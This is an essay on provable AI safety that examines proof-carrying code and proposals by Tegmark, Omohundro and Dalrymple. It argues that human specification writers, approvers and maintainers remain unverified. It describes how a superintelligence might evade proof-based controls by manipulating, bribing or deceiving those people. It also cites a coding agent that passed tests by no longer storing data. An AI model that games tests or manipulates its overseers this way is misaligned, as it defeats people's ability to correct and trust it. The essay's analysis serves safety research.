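# Human specification writers and approvers as the unverified link in provable safety

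## What a machine-checked proof guarantees and what it leaves to people

Provable safety is a proposal for controlling artificial intelligence by mathematical proof. Its supporters want to build computers, laboratory machines and weapons that run a program only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that it obeys a stated rule. They argue that this barrier would hold even against a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, because no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true. People would still choose the rules, approve changes to them and look after the machinery that checks the proofs. The question is whether the guarantee can be unconditional, holding however capable the adversary is and whatever people are led to believe.

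The proposal builds on formal verification, a branch of computer science. Ordinary testing runs a program on a selection of inputs, while formal verification covers all of them. Someone writes a specification, which is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the program must or must not do. The specification is distinct from the intent, which is what the people who commissioned the specification wanted it to say. A person or a piece of software then constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker, which is a small program or circuit, goes through the proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is quick and mechanical, so whoever uses the checker need not trust, or even understand, whoever found the proof.

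### Proof-carrying code

The central technique, proof-carrying code, is thirty years old. Necula and Lee introduced it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) so that an operating system's kernel, the core that controls everything else on the machine, could safely run code from an untrusted source. The code comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification, and the receiver checks the proof before running the code.

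One of their examples is a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each running process. An entry consists of two words of memory, a tag and a data word. A process may install its own code in the kernel to read its entry, and that code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel's designer writes this rule down as a safety policy, Necula and Lee's name for the specification, and publishes it. The core of the policy is a formula about r0, the address at which the entry begins:

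rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

Here rd(a) means that address a is safe to read, and wr(a) means that it is safe to write to. The data word sits eight bytes after the tag. The policy also includes the axioms and rules of inference that a proof may use, and a procedure for turning any program into a logical formula. The procedure works backward from the program's last instruction, adding a condition that the address is readable for each memory read and writable for each memory write. The result is the safety predicate, a single statement that, for all possible contents of the registers and memory, all these conditions hold if the published formula holds at the start.

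Anyone can produce the code. The producer writes the program, computes its safety predicate, proves the predicate, and ships the program with the proof. The receiver recomputes the predicate from the code it received and runs the checker to see whether the enclosed proof establishes it. The receiver loads the code only if the checker accepts the proof, and the code then runs at full speed with no further supervision.

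Tampering with the package doesn't help an attacker get around the policy. Changing the code will almost always change the predicate, so the old proof no longer fits. If an attacker changes both the code and the proof so that they still match, the result is another program that obeys the policy. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C, and it validated the proofs for four network packet filters (small programs that pick out the incoming traffic an application wants) in roughly one to three milliseconds each. The filters needed no supervision afterward, so they ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters in the standard interpreted system of the day.

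The receiver must still trust two things, which Necula named a year later in *Proof-Carrying Code*: the implementation of the checking algorithm and the soundness of the safety policy. These make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. Trusting the safety policy includes trusting its axioms, and Necula admits to having chosen those for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose. It also includes trusting the model of the processor. Necula and Lee left the cache, timing and interrupt behavior out of this model because they thought a complete description would be extremely complex and hard to trust. A program that leaked a secret through the timing of its memory accesses could therefore have a valid proof.

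Necula was arguing against digital signatures, with which a known person or compiler certifies a piece of code. He called them weak because they depend on personal authority, and even trusted persons "can make errors occasionally or even act maliciously". Yet the same paper leaves the writing of the safety policy to the compiler's designer "or a trusted person" who knows the system's conventions. His approach therefore still depends on personal authority, but that of whoever writes the policy rather than whoever writes the code. This is a real gain, since one carefully written policy can govern any number of programs from any number of strangers.

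### A valid proof of the wrong property

The packet filters show how narrow a proven property can be. Necula and Lee's policy limited which regions of memory each filter could access but not which packets it could reject, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed. They chose this deliberately because they wanted to protect the kernel and were content to let users write useless filters. A narrow specification becomes a problem when its author believes it covers more than it does.

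Take a program that is supposed to sort a list of numbers. A specification writer puts down the obvious requirement, that the output be in increasing order:

for every input list and every position i in the output, output[i] ≤ output[i + 1]

A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets the specification, because an empty list has no neighboring entries that could be out of order. The proof takes one line and is valid, so the checker is right to accept it, but the program does not do what the specification's writer intended.

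Requiring a sorting program's output to be in order and as long as the input is not enough, because a program that returns the right number of zeros would pass. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items of the input, each as many times as it occurred there. For a list of plain numbers, this determines the output completely, but it does not limit the running time. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the sorted one would still pass, and twenty distinct items have about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

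Real specification errors are harder to spot than the hole in the sorting specification, which is obvious once pointed out and which programmers have known how to fix for decades. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a program to translate a deliberately false claim into the language of Lean, a widely used proof checker. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The translation kept every symbol of the original, but it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

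Software tests fail in the same way. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing data, and passed every test. A proof would have caught this only if someone had thought to specify that the database must keep the data it receives. Experts do not reliably catch specification errors either. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that 80 of the 161 entries in a benchmark for verified code had arguably erroneous specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

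### From packet filters to superintelligence

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research proposed extending proof-carrying code to all the infrastructure that a dangerous AI might use. They think neural networks are probably too messy inside to verify easily. They would instead let neural networks discover knowledge and algorithms, have AI rewrite the results as conventional code with a proof attached, and establish a worldwide standard for hardware that runs only such code. They say this hardware could no more run unproven code than the physical universe could operate a perpetual motion machine.

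Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends beyond computers to other devices through what they call provable contracts, rules that secure hardware enforces by checking compliance before a device acts. In one of their examples, a terrorist group wants AI to help it design, manufacture and spread a virus. The design software would produce no molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones meant to disperse the virus would operate without a proof of safety. The devices would be unable to break these contracts, whereas courts can only deter people from breaking a contract by threatening sanctions.

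Because rules sometimes have to change, the proposal includes meta-contracts, which are rules about how provable contracts may be made or changed. A meta-contract might set a voting procedure for updates or require every contract to respect local law. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest-level meta-contracts might encode basic human values that all contracts must satisfy.

Their central claim is that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible", and they think proof is probably the only path to controllable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, if a safety property of some system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way. They add that beliefs and evidence cannot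 replace proof, because an adversary can easily manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence.

The central claim is true, and it fully answers one important worry, because a cleverer AI has no better chance of getting an invalid proof past a correct checker. But "provably impossible" always means impossible within some formal model, for some act that somebody has specified. The completeness theorem establishes what follows when a stated property lacks a proof, but it does not cover properties that nobody stated. People must still rely on their belief that the specification captures the intent, and an adversary can manipulate that kind of belief. Whether a further proof could remove that dependence is a separate question of logic.

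### What the proposal assigns to people

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. They want AI to do all of these except the specification, which they would keep "in the hands of humans, but assisted by AGI" so that no desirable property is left out. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in every area.) Under their rules, AI may also write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker".

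They argue that people need to understand only the specifications and the verifier, even if nobody can follow a proof about a system as complicated as a large language model. The verifier can be very short. The one for Metamath, an existing library of formal mathematics, has 300 lines of Python. They give no comparable figure for the specifications. They note that it is quite easy to formalize the statement that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but an intruder who talks an employee out of a password has valid credentials and so satisfies that specification.

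Military personnel carry out the rules for launching nuclear weapons today. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI systems will probably be able to manipulate humans through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, which would make small groups with great power targets. They propose putting the launch rules into provable contracts in tamper-resistant hardware, with precisely specified conditions for each permitted action.

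This takes the decision away from the officer on duty, but other people must have set the conditions beforehand, and under a meta-contract people can revise them later. An AI that can talk a launch officer into a catastrophic act might also mislead the specification writer it is assisting. The assistant helps before the specification is finished, so no proof of compliance with that specification can yet show that the assistant is safe. The paper does not connect these two passages, but it contains the beginnings of a reply. The danger it describes applies to small groups, whereas it expects society as a whole to agree on safety standards for AI, much as it does on those a new drug must meet before regulatory approval. A lie that works on one frightened officer at night may well fail on a large public body with months to deliberate, though how much large numbers and slow procedure improve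 safety is an empirical question.

Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that the social design of contracts needs "enormous work". They list protecting legal and governmental mechanisms against AI as an open problem, and warn that no amount of technical safety work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. So the paper's guarantee is conditional in places, despite its forceful slogans.

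### Specification writers, approvers and maintainers

People can affect the guarantee in three capacities, and a mistake does different damage in each.

A specification writer decides or drafts what must be proved, and so can change what the proof guarantees. In Necula's work the writer was the designer of the kernel or the compiler, and in the 2023 proposal it is a person with an AI assistant. If the writer leaves out a condition, as in the sorting example, every later proof may still be valid and every device may enforce exactly the text it received. The checker won't detect the omission, because it only checks proofs against the specification it is given.

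An approver is a person whose consent is needed to adopt a specification, change a rule or grant an exception. Voters under a meta-contract are approvers. So are the officials in another of Tegmark and Omohundro's schemes, in which a regulatory agency gives projects it has approved as safe the steady supply of cryptographic tokens that their AI hardware needs to keep working. Approvers may not write any part of a specification, but they determine which specification is in force and for whom. Deceiving an approver can therefore be enough to replace a good rule with a bad one through a procedure that the hardware correctly accepts as valid.

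A maintainer can alter the trusted base, which consists of the checker, its axioms and the hardware that runs it. If AI is barred from writing the checker, a human must write it and repair any defects that are found. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean itself, the kind of defect that can let a false proof through. Necula considered it an advantage that a single checker serves many applications, because constant use makes it more reliable. But a bad change to the checker also reaches all of those applications at once, and can make the checker accept a false proof that a system meets its specification, however good the specification is.

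A mechanism helps little if the people in charge of it set it badly. As an example, Tegmark and Omohundro write that the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for fifteen years.

### The falling price of proof

For most of the history of formal verification, its cost meant that these questions had little practical importance. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4, a small operating-system kernel and the field's best-known success, took 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. In December 2025, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change the economics because a language model's tendency to make things up does no harm when a checker rejects every invalid proof. A week earlier, Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, had reported that AI systems given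 both the program and the specification completed the proof in 96% of cases, up from 68% the year before. When they received only the specification and had to write the program too, they succeeded in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

Those numbers are already out of date. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. In August 2026 Claude also produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reports that the humans involved set some priorities and offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics.

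Proofs are now easier to produce, which makes the 2023 proposal far more practical than when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote it and shifts the burden to the parts that people supply. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company verifies software, say the bottleneck is now specification, modeling and the choice of assumptions. They point out that before anyone can prove a simple queue correct, someone has to decide whether to prove memory safety or the order in which items come out, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations count as indivisible. They say experts spent years on the specification for seL4 before any proof mattered.

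The Fermat proof also needed this sort of check. Lean could confirm that the argument was valid, but a valid argument for a subtly different theorem would not have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to compare the theorem's statement with the one in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics. This was possible because mathematicians have long agreed on what the theorem states. Tegmark and Omohundro do not claim to have a comparable specification of "don't harm humans". They say that work on provable safety can begin with things that are easy to specify, such as cybersecurity.

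## The argument that no proof can vouch for its own specification

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to begin, but Tegmark and Omohundro want provable contracts to cover harm to people as well. Someone would then have to establish that a formal rule about harm says what its authors meant, and it is natural to hope for a proof of that too. The argument against this hope takes six steps:

1. A machine-checked proof relates formal objects to each other. It establishes that a program meets a specification, given a formal model of the machine and its surroundings.
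2. The intent is not a formal object. It is what certain people want to happen, or not to happen, in the world.
3. "This specification matches the intent" is therefore a further claim, and the proof does not bear on it.
4. To prove that claim, someone must first express the intent formally, which means writing another specification.
5. The new proof relates the old specification to the new one. Whether the new one matches the intent is again a further claim.
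6. Adding more specifications only repeats steps 4 and 5, and any real chain of them is finite. Somebody accepts the last one because they judge that it says what they want.

Every formal safety guarantee therefore depends on at least one judgement that no proof covers. This argument does not rely on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove. It would hold even in a logic that could prove or disprove every statement, because the difficulty is in choosing which statement to prove.

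The last judgement can be easy or hard even if the argument is sound. If engineers prove that a 5,000-line specification of a bank's software implies a one-page statement about who may move whose money, people have only the one page to judge and are more likely to get it right. The last judgement can be easier still in pure mathematics, as it was for Fermat's Last Theorem, and step 2 then has little force. Step 2 has the most force for words like "harm", where the intent concerns the physical world and people disagree about what they want.

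### Smith, Fetzer and the meaning of "correct"

Computer scientists had this dispute long before anyone applied it to superintelligence. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, counted the complexity of real specifications among the reasons formal verification would be hard to justify and manage. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which he presented to a congress of physicians against nuclear war. He began with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, radar at the American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and the station reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was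 in New York.

A proof of correctness would probably not have helped, because the program did what its designers' model of the world called for, and that model left out the moon. Smith pointed out that mathematical logic has a precise theory of how a program corresponds to a model, but that nobody had a theory of how a model corresponds to the world. He thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to describe the usual proofs as proofs of correctness, and proposed "relative consistency" instead, since they show only that a program and a specification agree.

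One of his examples has the same kind of gap as the sorting specification, because a program that must split 14 into two factors may return 1 and 14. In another, a contract for a refrigerator might specify its temperature, power use, cost and volume. A cool plastic bag could satisfy that contract, and so could a refrigerator that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract is also too strict, because a customer who unplugs a working refrigerator can complain that it no longer stays at the stated temperature. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which a proof checker lacks.

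Smith also asked whose intent a correct system should match. In his example, the people want peace, which the president takes to mean a strong defense. The defense department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and the weapons' designers ask for radar monitoring. Eventually a technician writes a program to tell two volts from four on a particular wire. The program may be exactly what the technician's superiors ordered and still not serve what the public wanted. If intent means what the commissioning body wanted, then even a specification that matches it perfectly is only as good as that body's understanding of the problem.

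His remarks about human operators also apply to approvers. Designers cannot predict what an operator will do, so they tend to specify a system's behavior relative to the operator's actions. The proof can then show that the system will raise a line by three volts on command, but not that it will launch a missile only if the attack is real. Similarly, a provable contract could guarantee that a device acts only after a valid approval, but not that the approval was wise. Yet the people at the threat-assessment meeting supplied the judgment that the machine lacked. Removing people from a system makes it easier to prove things about the system, but it also removes those who might notice that an apparent attack is only the moon.

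In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but not about a program running on a physical machine, whose behavior only experience can confirm. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry joint letter that he had misunderstood what verification was for. Hähnle replies more calmly to arguments of this kind in *Program and Code*. He uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what produces signals in a computer, and draws on this distinction to refute a well-known claim that verification is impossible. People can prove theorems about programs in this sense, but Hähnle also concedes that it takes a further step to get from a theorem about the program to a fact about the chip. Fetzer cited Smith's paper when he returned to the subject in *Philosophical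 aspects of program verification* (1991).

Fetzer's argument concerns the gap between mathematics and machinery, whereas the regress would remain even on a perfect machine. There is more agreement about the regress than the quarrel over Fetzer's argument suggests. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". A post by egdaylight sets her words beside Smith's and quotes her view that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. More careful requirements would prevent many of these accidents, but perhaps not all. Discussing the moonrise case in *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin observes that some failures have causes so subtle that only experience revealed them.

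### A bound with four terms

A short inequality shows how much a proof contributes to safety. Call an outcome harm if the intent was to rule it out. Let S be the event that the specification misses the intent, M that the formal model misses the world in some way that matters, T that the trusted base is faulty, and A that somebody wrongly approves a specification, a change or an exception. If none of these happens, the proof does its job and the harm cannot occur. Harm therefore requires at least one of them, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances:

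Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(S) + Pr(M) + Pr(T) + Pr(A)

The inequality does not require the four events to be independent. With invented figures of 1 percent for the specification, 2 percent for the model, 0.1 percent for the trusted base and 1 percent for approvals, the chance of harm is at most 4.1 percent. It may be much lower, since a flaw does damage only if something triggers it. Some proposals aim to prove only that the chance of harm is below a stated figure, which must then be added to the sum.

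A proof removes the term for the chance that the code violates its specification, and in ordinary software that chance is often large. It does not reduce the other four terms. The specification is the same text before and after the proof. The model is a premise of the proof, so the proof cannot be evidence for it, and Andrew Dickson has argued that nobody can model the physical world closely enough for such proofs to give strong guarantees. A faulty checker would accept bad proofs as well as good ones. Engineers can verify the checker, but only with another checker, which then joins the trusted base. The proof also does not cover approval, which is a human act.

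The work around a proof can lower some of these terms. Smith thought attempting a proof was very useful because it forces people to make their model explicit and exposes many simple bugs. This benefit depends on people doing the thinking. If an AI system produces the proof and nobody works through it, the code is just as well verified, but people may have learned nothing about their specification.

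Engineers usually estimate such terms from experience. A missing condition in a long specification may do no harm for decades because the circumstances that would expose it never come up. An adversary looks for those circumstances and brings them about. The chance of a wrong approval can also rise under attack. Suppose an approver wrongly grants one honest but mistaken request in a thousand. An adversary who submits a thousand requests, each with the same independent chance of approval, will get at least one through about 63 percent of the time. An adversary who can also choose the wording, the timing and the approver will need fewer requests.

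Steve Omohundro made much the same point about the physical world in an online discussion in August 2024. He distinguished uncertainty that an adversary cannot affect, for which ordinary probability is enough, from apparently random events that an adversary can influence. He wrote that mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but that an adversary who tampers with the beams' manufacture can make those models false. His remedy was to model the possible tampering as well, but this does not show that the expanded model covers everything it needs to.

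An adversary will target whichever term is easiest to exploit, so reducing the others brings little benefit. Cutting the chance of a faulty checker from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent hardly matters if one approval in a hundred is wrong. An unconditional guarantee would need all four terms to be zero against every possible adversary, and by the regress argument, no proof can establish that for the specification.

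A method can be worth having even if it doesn't bring the sum to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since joined Nate Soares in calling for a halt to building superintelligence, wrote in 2022 that he was pessimistic because existing techniques fell far short of producing an AI that would probably not kill everyone. He said he was not demanding "provable" alignment or absolute certainty, which would be a much higher standard. By his standard, a method that brought the sum down to a few percent would be an enormous advance, if that figure still held against a superintelligence.

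### Why manipulation is hard to forbid

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and on AI safety, doubts that anyone can write a rule against tampering with people's judgement, an obvious safeguard if that judgement is the weak point. He raised this in 2023 in the discussion of David Dalrymple's safety plan, *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). Dai's own list of catastrophes included "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane", meaning that AI systems flood the world with messages so persuasive that people can no longer think straight. He considered this one of the hardest catastrophes to specify formally.

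A rule against manipulation has to distinguish it from honest persuasion, and simple tests fail. A test for falsehood would miss true statements that mislead by omission, and a test for frightening people or changing their minds would flag accurate fire warnings and good teachers. Dai asked how anyone could check whether an AI-generated argument is meant to convince people of something that is wrong according to their actual values or sound philosophical reasoning. A formal check would need a formal account of those values or that reasoning, so he called the problem "values-complete or metaphilosophy-complete", meaning that solving it seems to require having specified human values or having solved metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it sound. Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy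 before they can trust AI on crucial questions about the long-run future.

An older example of Dai's illustrates the difficulty for provable contracts. Someone builds an impregnable fortress around their property. An unfriendly AI then persuades them to replace their goals with its own, using a philosophical argument that is extremely convincing but wrong. Nobody has breached a wall, so a formal rule about walls and locks would not be violated, but it is unclear whether the owner's property rights are still secure.

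A complete definition of manipulation is far off, as Dai argues, but partial rules can still be useful. A rule could cap the number of messages an AI system sends, or forbid it to contact approvers at all, without mentioning human values. Such rules would also block good advice. A ban on talking to specification writers, for example, would end the AI assistance that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on to keep specifications complete.

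### Coarse rules against catastrophe

Omohundro responds to worries about specification by arguing that the most important rules can be rough. In a discussion soon after the 2023 paper appeared, he agreed that working out what to guard against and what the rules should be was "not at all trivial", and said it should be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade. But he thought coarse constraints were enough to prevent existentially bad outcomes. For example, he said all software should come with proofs that it has no memory leaks, out-of-bounds memory accesses or infinite loops and does not expose private information. Robots, cars and planes should not crash into things or harm people. For dangerous technologies, he expected to start with digitally checkable versions of existing rules, such as the American health authorities' rules for laboratories handling dangerous organisms.

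Some of these rules are much closer to being formal than others. Whether a program reads outside its own memory is a question about the program, and specification writers have settled ways of stating it. Whether a program exposes private information depends on someone having marked what is private. "Do not harm humans" is about the world, which makes it hard to formalize even before anyone takes up the philosophical question of what harm is. A critic in the same discussion asked for a formula that takes an image 1,024 pixels square and gives the probability that it shows a dog. The best anyone can do is train a neural network on pictures of dogs and adopt whatever function it computes, which amounts to trusting the network. "Virus", "terrorist" and "help" are harder to define than "dog". Existing laboratory rules have the same problem because they rely on human readers to apply common sense,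 as the refrigerator contract does.

Omohundro also hoped that digital twins, which are detailed simulations of physical systems, would help people choose specifications. These simulations could expose rules with plainly bad consequences. But Smith had objected in 1985 that simulations test a program against a model without testing whether the model matches the world. The designers of the Thule station, who had not accounted for the moon, would have left it out of a digital twin as well.

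The coarse-rules reply works best where dangerous acts require one of a few machines. A DNA synthesizer that blocks a fixed list of sequences will block them even if an AI has persuaded every operator to make them. Nobody has to define manipulation to get this protection, because the rule stops the act itself, however the people involved were persuaded. To that extent, Omohundro has an answer to Dai. But the rule does not prevent harm that people can do without the controlled machines, and it works only as long as nobody persuades those who can change the list to do so.

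In August 2024, Dai asked Omohundro whether he expected to formalize social systems, and the properties people want from them, using present-day philosophy. Dai was skeptical partly because of his background in cryptography, where, he wrote, security proofs or the formal definitions of "security" often turn out to be wrong, even after decades of research. Omohundro replied that the immediate task was to protect basic systems such as voting, communication and banking against definable classes of attack, and that the deeper philosophical issues could come later. He suggested formalizing mechanisms like prediction markets and particular voting schemes, so that people could be confident that the infrastructure implements them. Dai answered that this plan was more feasible but much less ambitious, and that it left AI-made bioweapons and his point about persuasion unaddressed. Omohundro considered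 it only the initial stage, needed before anyone could build more advanced protections.

They were partly talking about different things. The method can readily prove that a voting machine counts correctly, and such a proof is worth having. It would guarantee that the result reflects the votes, but it would still hold if an AI had misled most of the voters.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, 2024) ranks ways of obtaining a safety specification on eight levels, from level 0, where developers use no specification, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything people might want in every context. A level 7 specification would meet Dai's objection, because it would contain the account of human values that a definition of manipulation needs. But somebody would have to judge whether it had reached level 7, and it is hard to imagine a document that would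 be harder to check. A short list of forbidden acts is far easier to check but leaves far more out. The ranking is useful for comparing proposals, but a specification at a higher level still depends on the final judgement in the regress and may make that judgement harder.

### Auditing specifications instead of plans

Dalrymple's plan, first called Open Agency Architecture and later Safeguarded AI, is the most deliberate attempt to keep a superintelligence from fooling the people in charge. It keeps the superintelligence in a sealed computing environment and lets out only plans for tasks of limited scope and duration. The specification requires the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps the completion of a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than an ideal future. Dalrymple concedes that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify. He wants AI systems of roughly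 human ability to do much of the work of formalizing science, from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics, so that people can write high-level rules that connect all the way down to physics.

People would check the specification and the ontology, the formal list of the kinds of things the model contains. Dalrymple expects this to be feasible because scientific principles and requirements are generally much simpler than engineering blueprints. The superintelligence's plans are likely to be too complex for people to understand, so software would check a proof that each plan meets the specification. People would also look at simulated consequences of plans, but only to discover safety properties they had forgotten to write down.

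When developers train an AI on human approval, an output that wins approval by fooling people earns the same reward as one that deserves it, so training can produce deception that nobody intended. Dalrymple makes a good argument that the plan avoids this usual source of deceptive outputs, because the superintelligence must satisfy a proof checker and is not optimized for people's reactions.

Dai said he could find nothing in the plan that dealt with the catastrophe he had described, and Dalrymple answered by separating accident from misuse. He wrote that the plan bypasses the accident by accepting only one form of argument from a superintelligence, a demonstration that a proposed policy (a much smaller neural network) satisfies the specification when combined with a model of an Earth-like situation. "There is nothing normative in such an argument", so the superintelligence never has to tell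 people what they should value. The normative arguments "all take place before/while drafting the spec", and Dalrymple said people should use AI assistants that are not smarter than humans for that work.

Dalrymple granted that misuse remained possible. The plan's model of the world is meant to be largely agnostic about how people behave, but someone could replace that model with a detailed one of how human nervous systems respond to language. The superintelligence would still offer only descriptive arguments about its policy, but the policy would probably start persuading people once it was running. Dalrymple left that danger to another part of his plan, which relies on worldwide limits on computing power and monitoring to enforce them.

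If nobody misused the system, he said, two features of the scoring would steer the search away from policies that spread propaganda. The score penalizes a policy for making the world diverge from the course it would have taken with no powerful AI acting. The model also treats human decisions as so uncertain that it assigns them no definite probabilities, so the best way to limit the worst possible divergence is to leave people alone. Dai asked how anyone would define divergence. Everything an AI does has butterfly effects on the future, he argued, and he could not see how the two features would permit those effects while forbidding propaganda. Nobody in the discussion supplied a definition. Another participant suggested that propaganda might be unnecessary, since the plan already presupposes global agreement to follow what the superintelligence proposes, but admitted that this did not directly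 answer Dai's question.

Persuasion can enter the plan at several points. The superintelligence doesn't need to win over a human supervisor when it submits a proposal, which is an improvement on schemes in which people judge proposals by how good they look. But the policy that comes out of the box will act among people, and whether it can manipulate them depends on the undefined measure of divergence. So does the plan's safeguard, a timer on each policy that lets people change course periodically. Dalrymple adds the condition that the specification be good enough to keep most humans "physically and mentally intact", which rules out the catastrophe that Dai thought nobody could specify. If a policy left people alive but badly misled, those same people would write and approve the next specification.

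The plan moves the risk of persuasion to the drafting stage, as Dalrymple's answer more or less acknowledges. This has advantages, since several teams can draft independently and an assistant of human ability is a less frightening adviser than a superintelligence. But people of ordinary intelligence mislead each other all the time, and an assistant no smarter than a human may still be much more patient and better informed about the person it is talking to. Someone also has to establish that it is no smarter in the respects that matter. The same kind of system would write much of the formal science that the auditors read. The plan's protection against persuasion therefore depends heavily on how well people audit specifications, which needs to be tested experimentally.

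Dalrymple called the plan more of a research agenda than something humanity entirely knows how to build. He put its chance of working in time at about 30 percent and said he would love to see a more feasible plan.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist, turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He supports the research as one part of a varied portfolio but does not believe any of its approaches would guarantee safety. "Safety is a system property", he wrote in the August 2024 discussion, and the system includes the social and technical surroundings. Smith had made a similar point about systems made of computers and people, where "nothing is gained by showing that one cog in a misshapen wheel" is a good cog.

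Hatfield-Dodds posed the exercise of writing a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on genetic engineering and protection against pandemics. The same procedure can be part of a defense against a pandemic or a step toward causing one. Which it is depends partly on who is doing the work, what they plan to do next and who else will see the results. A specification that covers only the laboratory's machines omits all of this. Hatfield-Dodds recommended combining formal verification with empirical methods and using whatever works in practice. One of the paper's supporters replied that the paper itself allows for other routes to quantitative guarantees, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

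The disagreement led to a bet. One project that Omohundro and others had proposed was a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, and Hatfield-Dodds offered odds of up to ten to one that nobody would succeed by the end of 2026. A supporter of the research took the bet, and some months later put his own chance of winning below 10 percent because no relevant project had started. While they were settling the terms, someone suggested defining "pick a lock" more precisely, for example by settling whether a custom device would count if it opened the lock by a mechanical operation that no locksmith had thought of. Another participant objected that any definition would have unforeseen holes, and that finding a good one was a large part of what the project had to achieve. The objector proposed that a trusted third party decide whether the proof's definition was adequate. Hatfield-Dodds nominated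 an arbiter, who accepted and expected to defer to a majority vote among colleagues.

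## Changing the rules and granting exceptions

The two sides of the lock bet could leave "pick a lock" loosely defined because an arbiter would settle doubtful cases afterward. A device that enforces a rule by itself has no arbiter unless its designers provide one. They have to decide in advance whether anyone may change the rule or make an exception to it.

If nobody may change a rule, every mistake in it is permanent. A DNA synthesizer with an unchangeable list of forbidden sequences would keep blocking a vaccine ingredient that someone had listed by accident. It would also keep making any pathogen that biologists identified after the factory sealed the list. If people may change the list, they can correct both mistakes, but an adversary can also change it by misleading them.

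### Proofs that hold whatever people do

A proof about a machine that works among people has to assume something about what the people will do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, and remark that such a model would itself amount to AGI. They suggest treating people as nondeterministic instead, which means listing the ways a person might behave without saying how likely each one is. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every combination of listed behaviors across all the people in the model.

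Let H be the set of behavior profiles, and let Pr_h be the probabilities that apply when people behave according to profile h. A guarantee that the chance of breaking the specification is at most ε then requires:

Pr_h(violation) ≤ ε for every h in H

This is much stricter than an average. Suppose an operator presses a certain button on one day in a million, and pressing it always causes a disaster. The daily risk is one in a million under a model that assigns a probability to the press, but 1 under the nondeterministic model, because H includes the profile in which the operator presses the button. The stricter figure is the right one against an adversary, since a persuasive enough AI could turn a rare act into a certain one. It also removes the need to estimate how persuadable the operator is.

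For a synthesizer with a sealed list, such a proof can establish that the machine never makes a listed sequence, whatever anyone believes or signs. If the designers then let two officials sign exceptions, that statement becomes false, because H includes the profile in which both sign. The designers can still prove that the machine won't make a listed sequence unless both officials have signed. That guarantee holds even if an AI has fooled both of them into signing, but it no longer prevents the machine from making the sequence.

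The verifier could recover the stronger statement by removing from H every profile in which the officials sign a harmful exception. But this assumes that the officials never make a serious mistake, and the adversary will try to cause one. A guarantee of this kind therefore holds against persuasion only for properties that no approver can waive.

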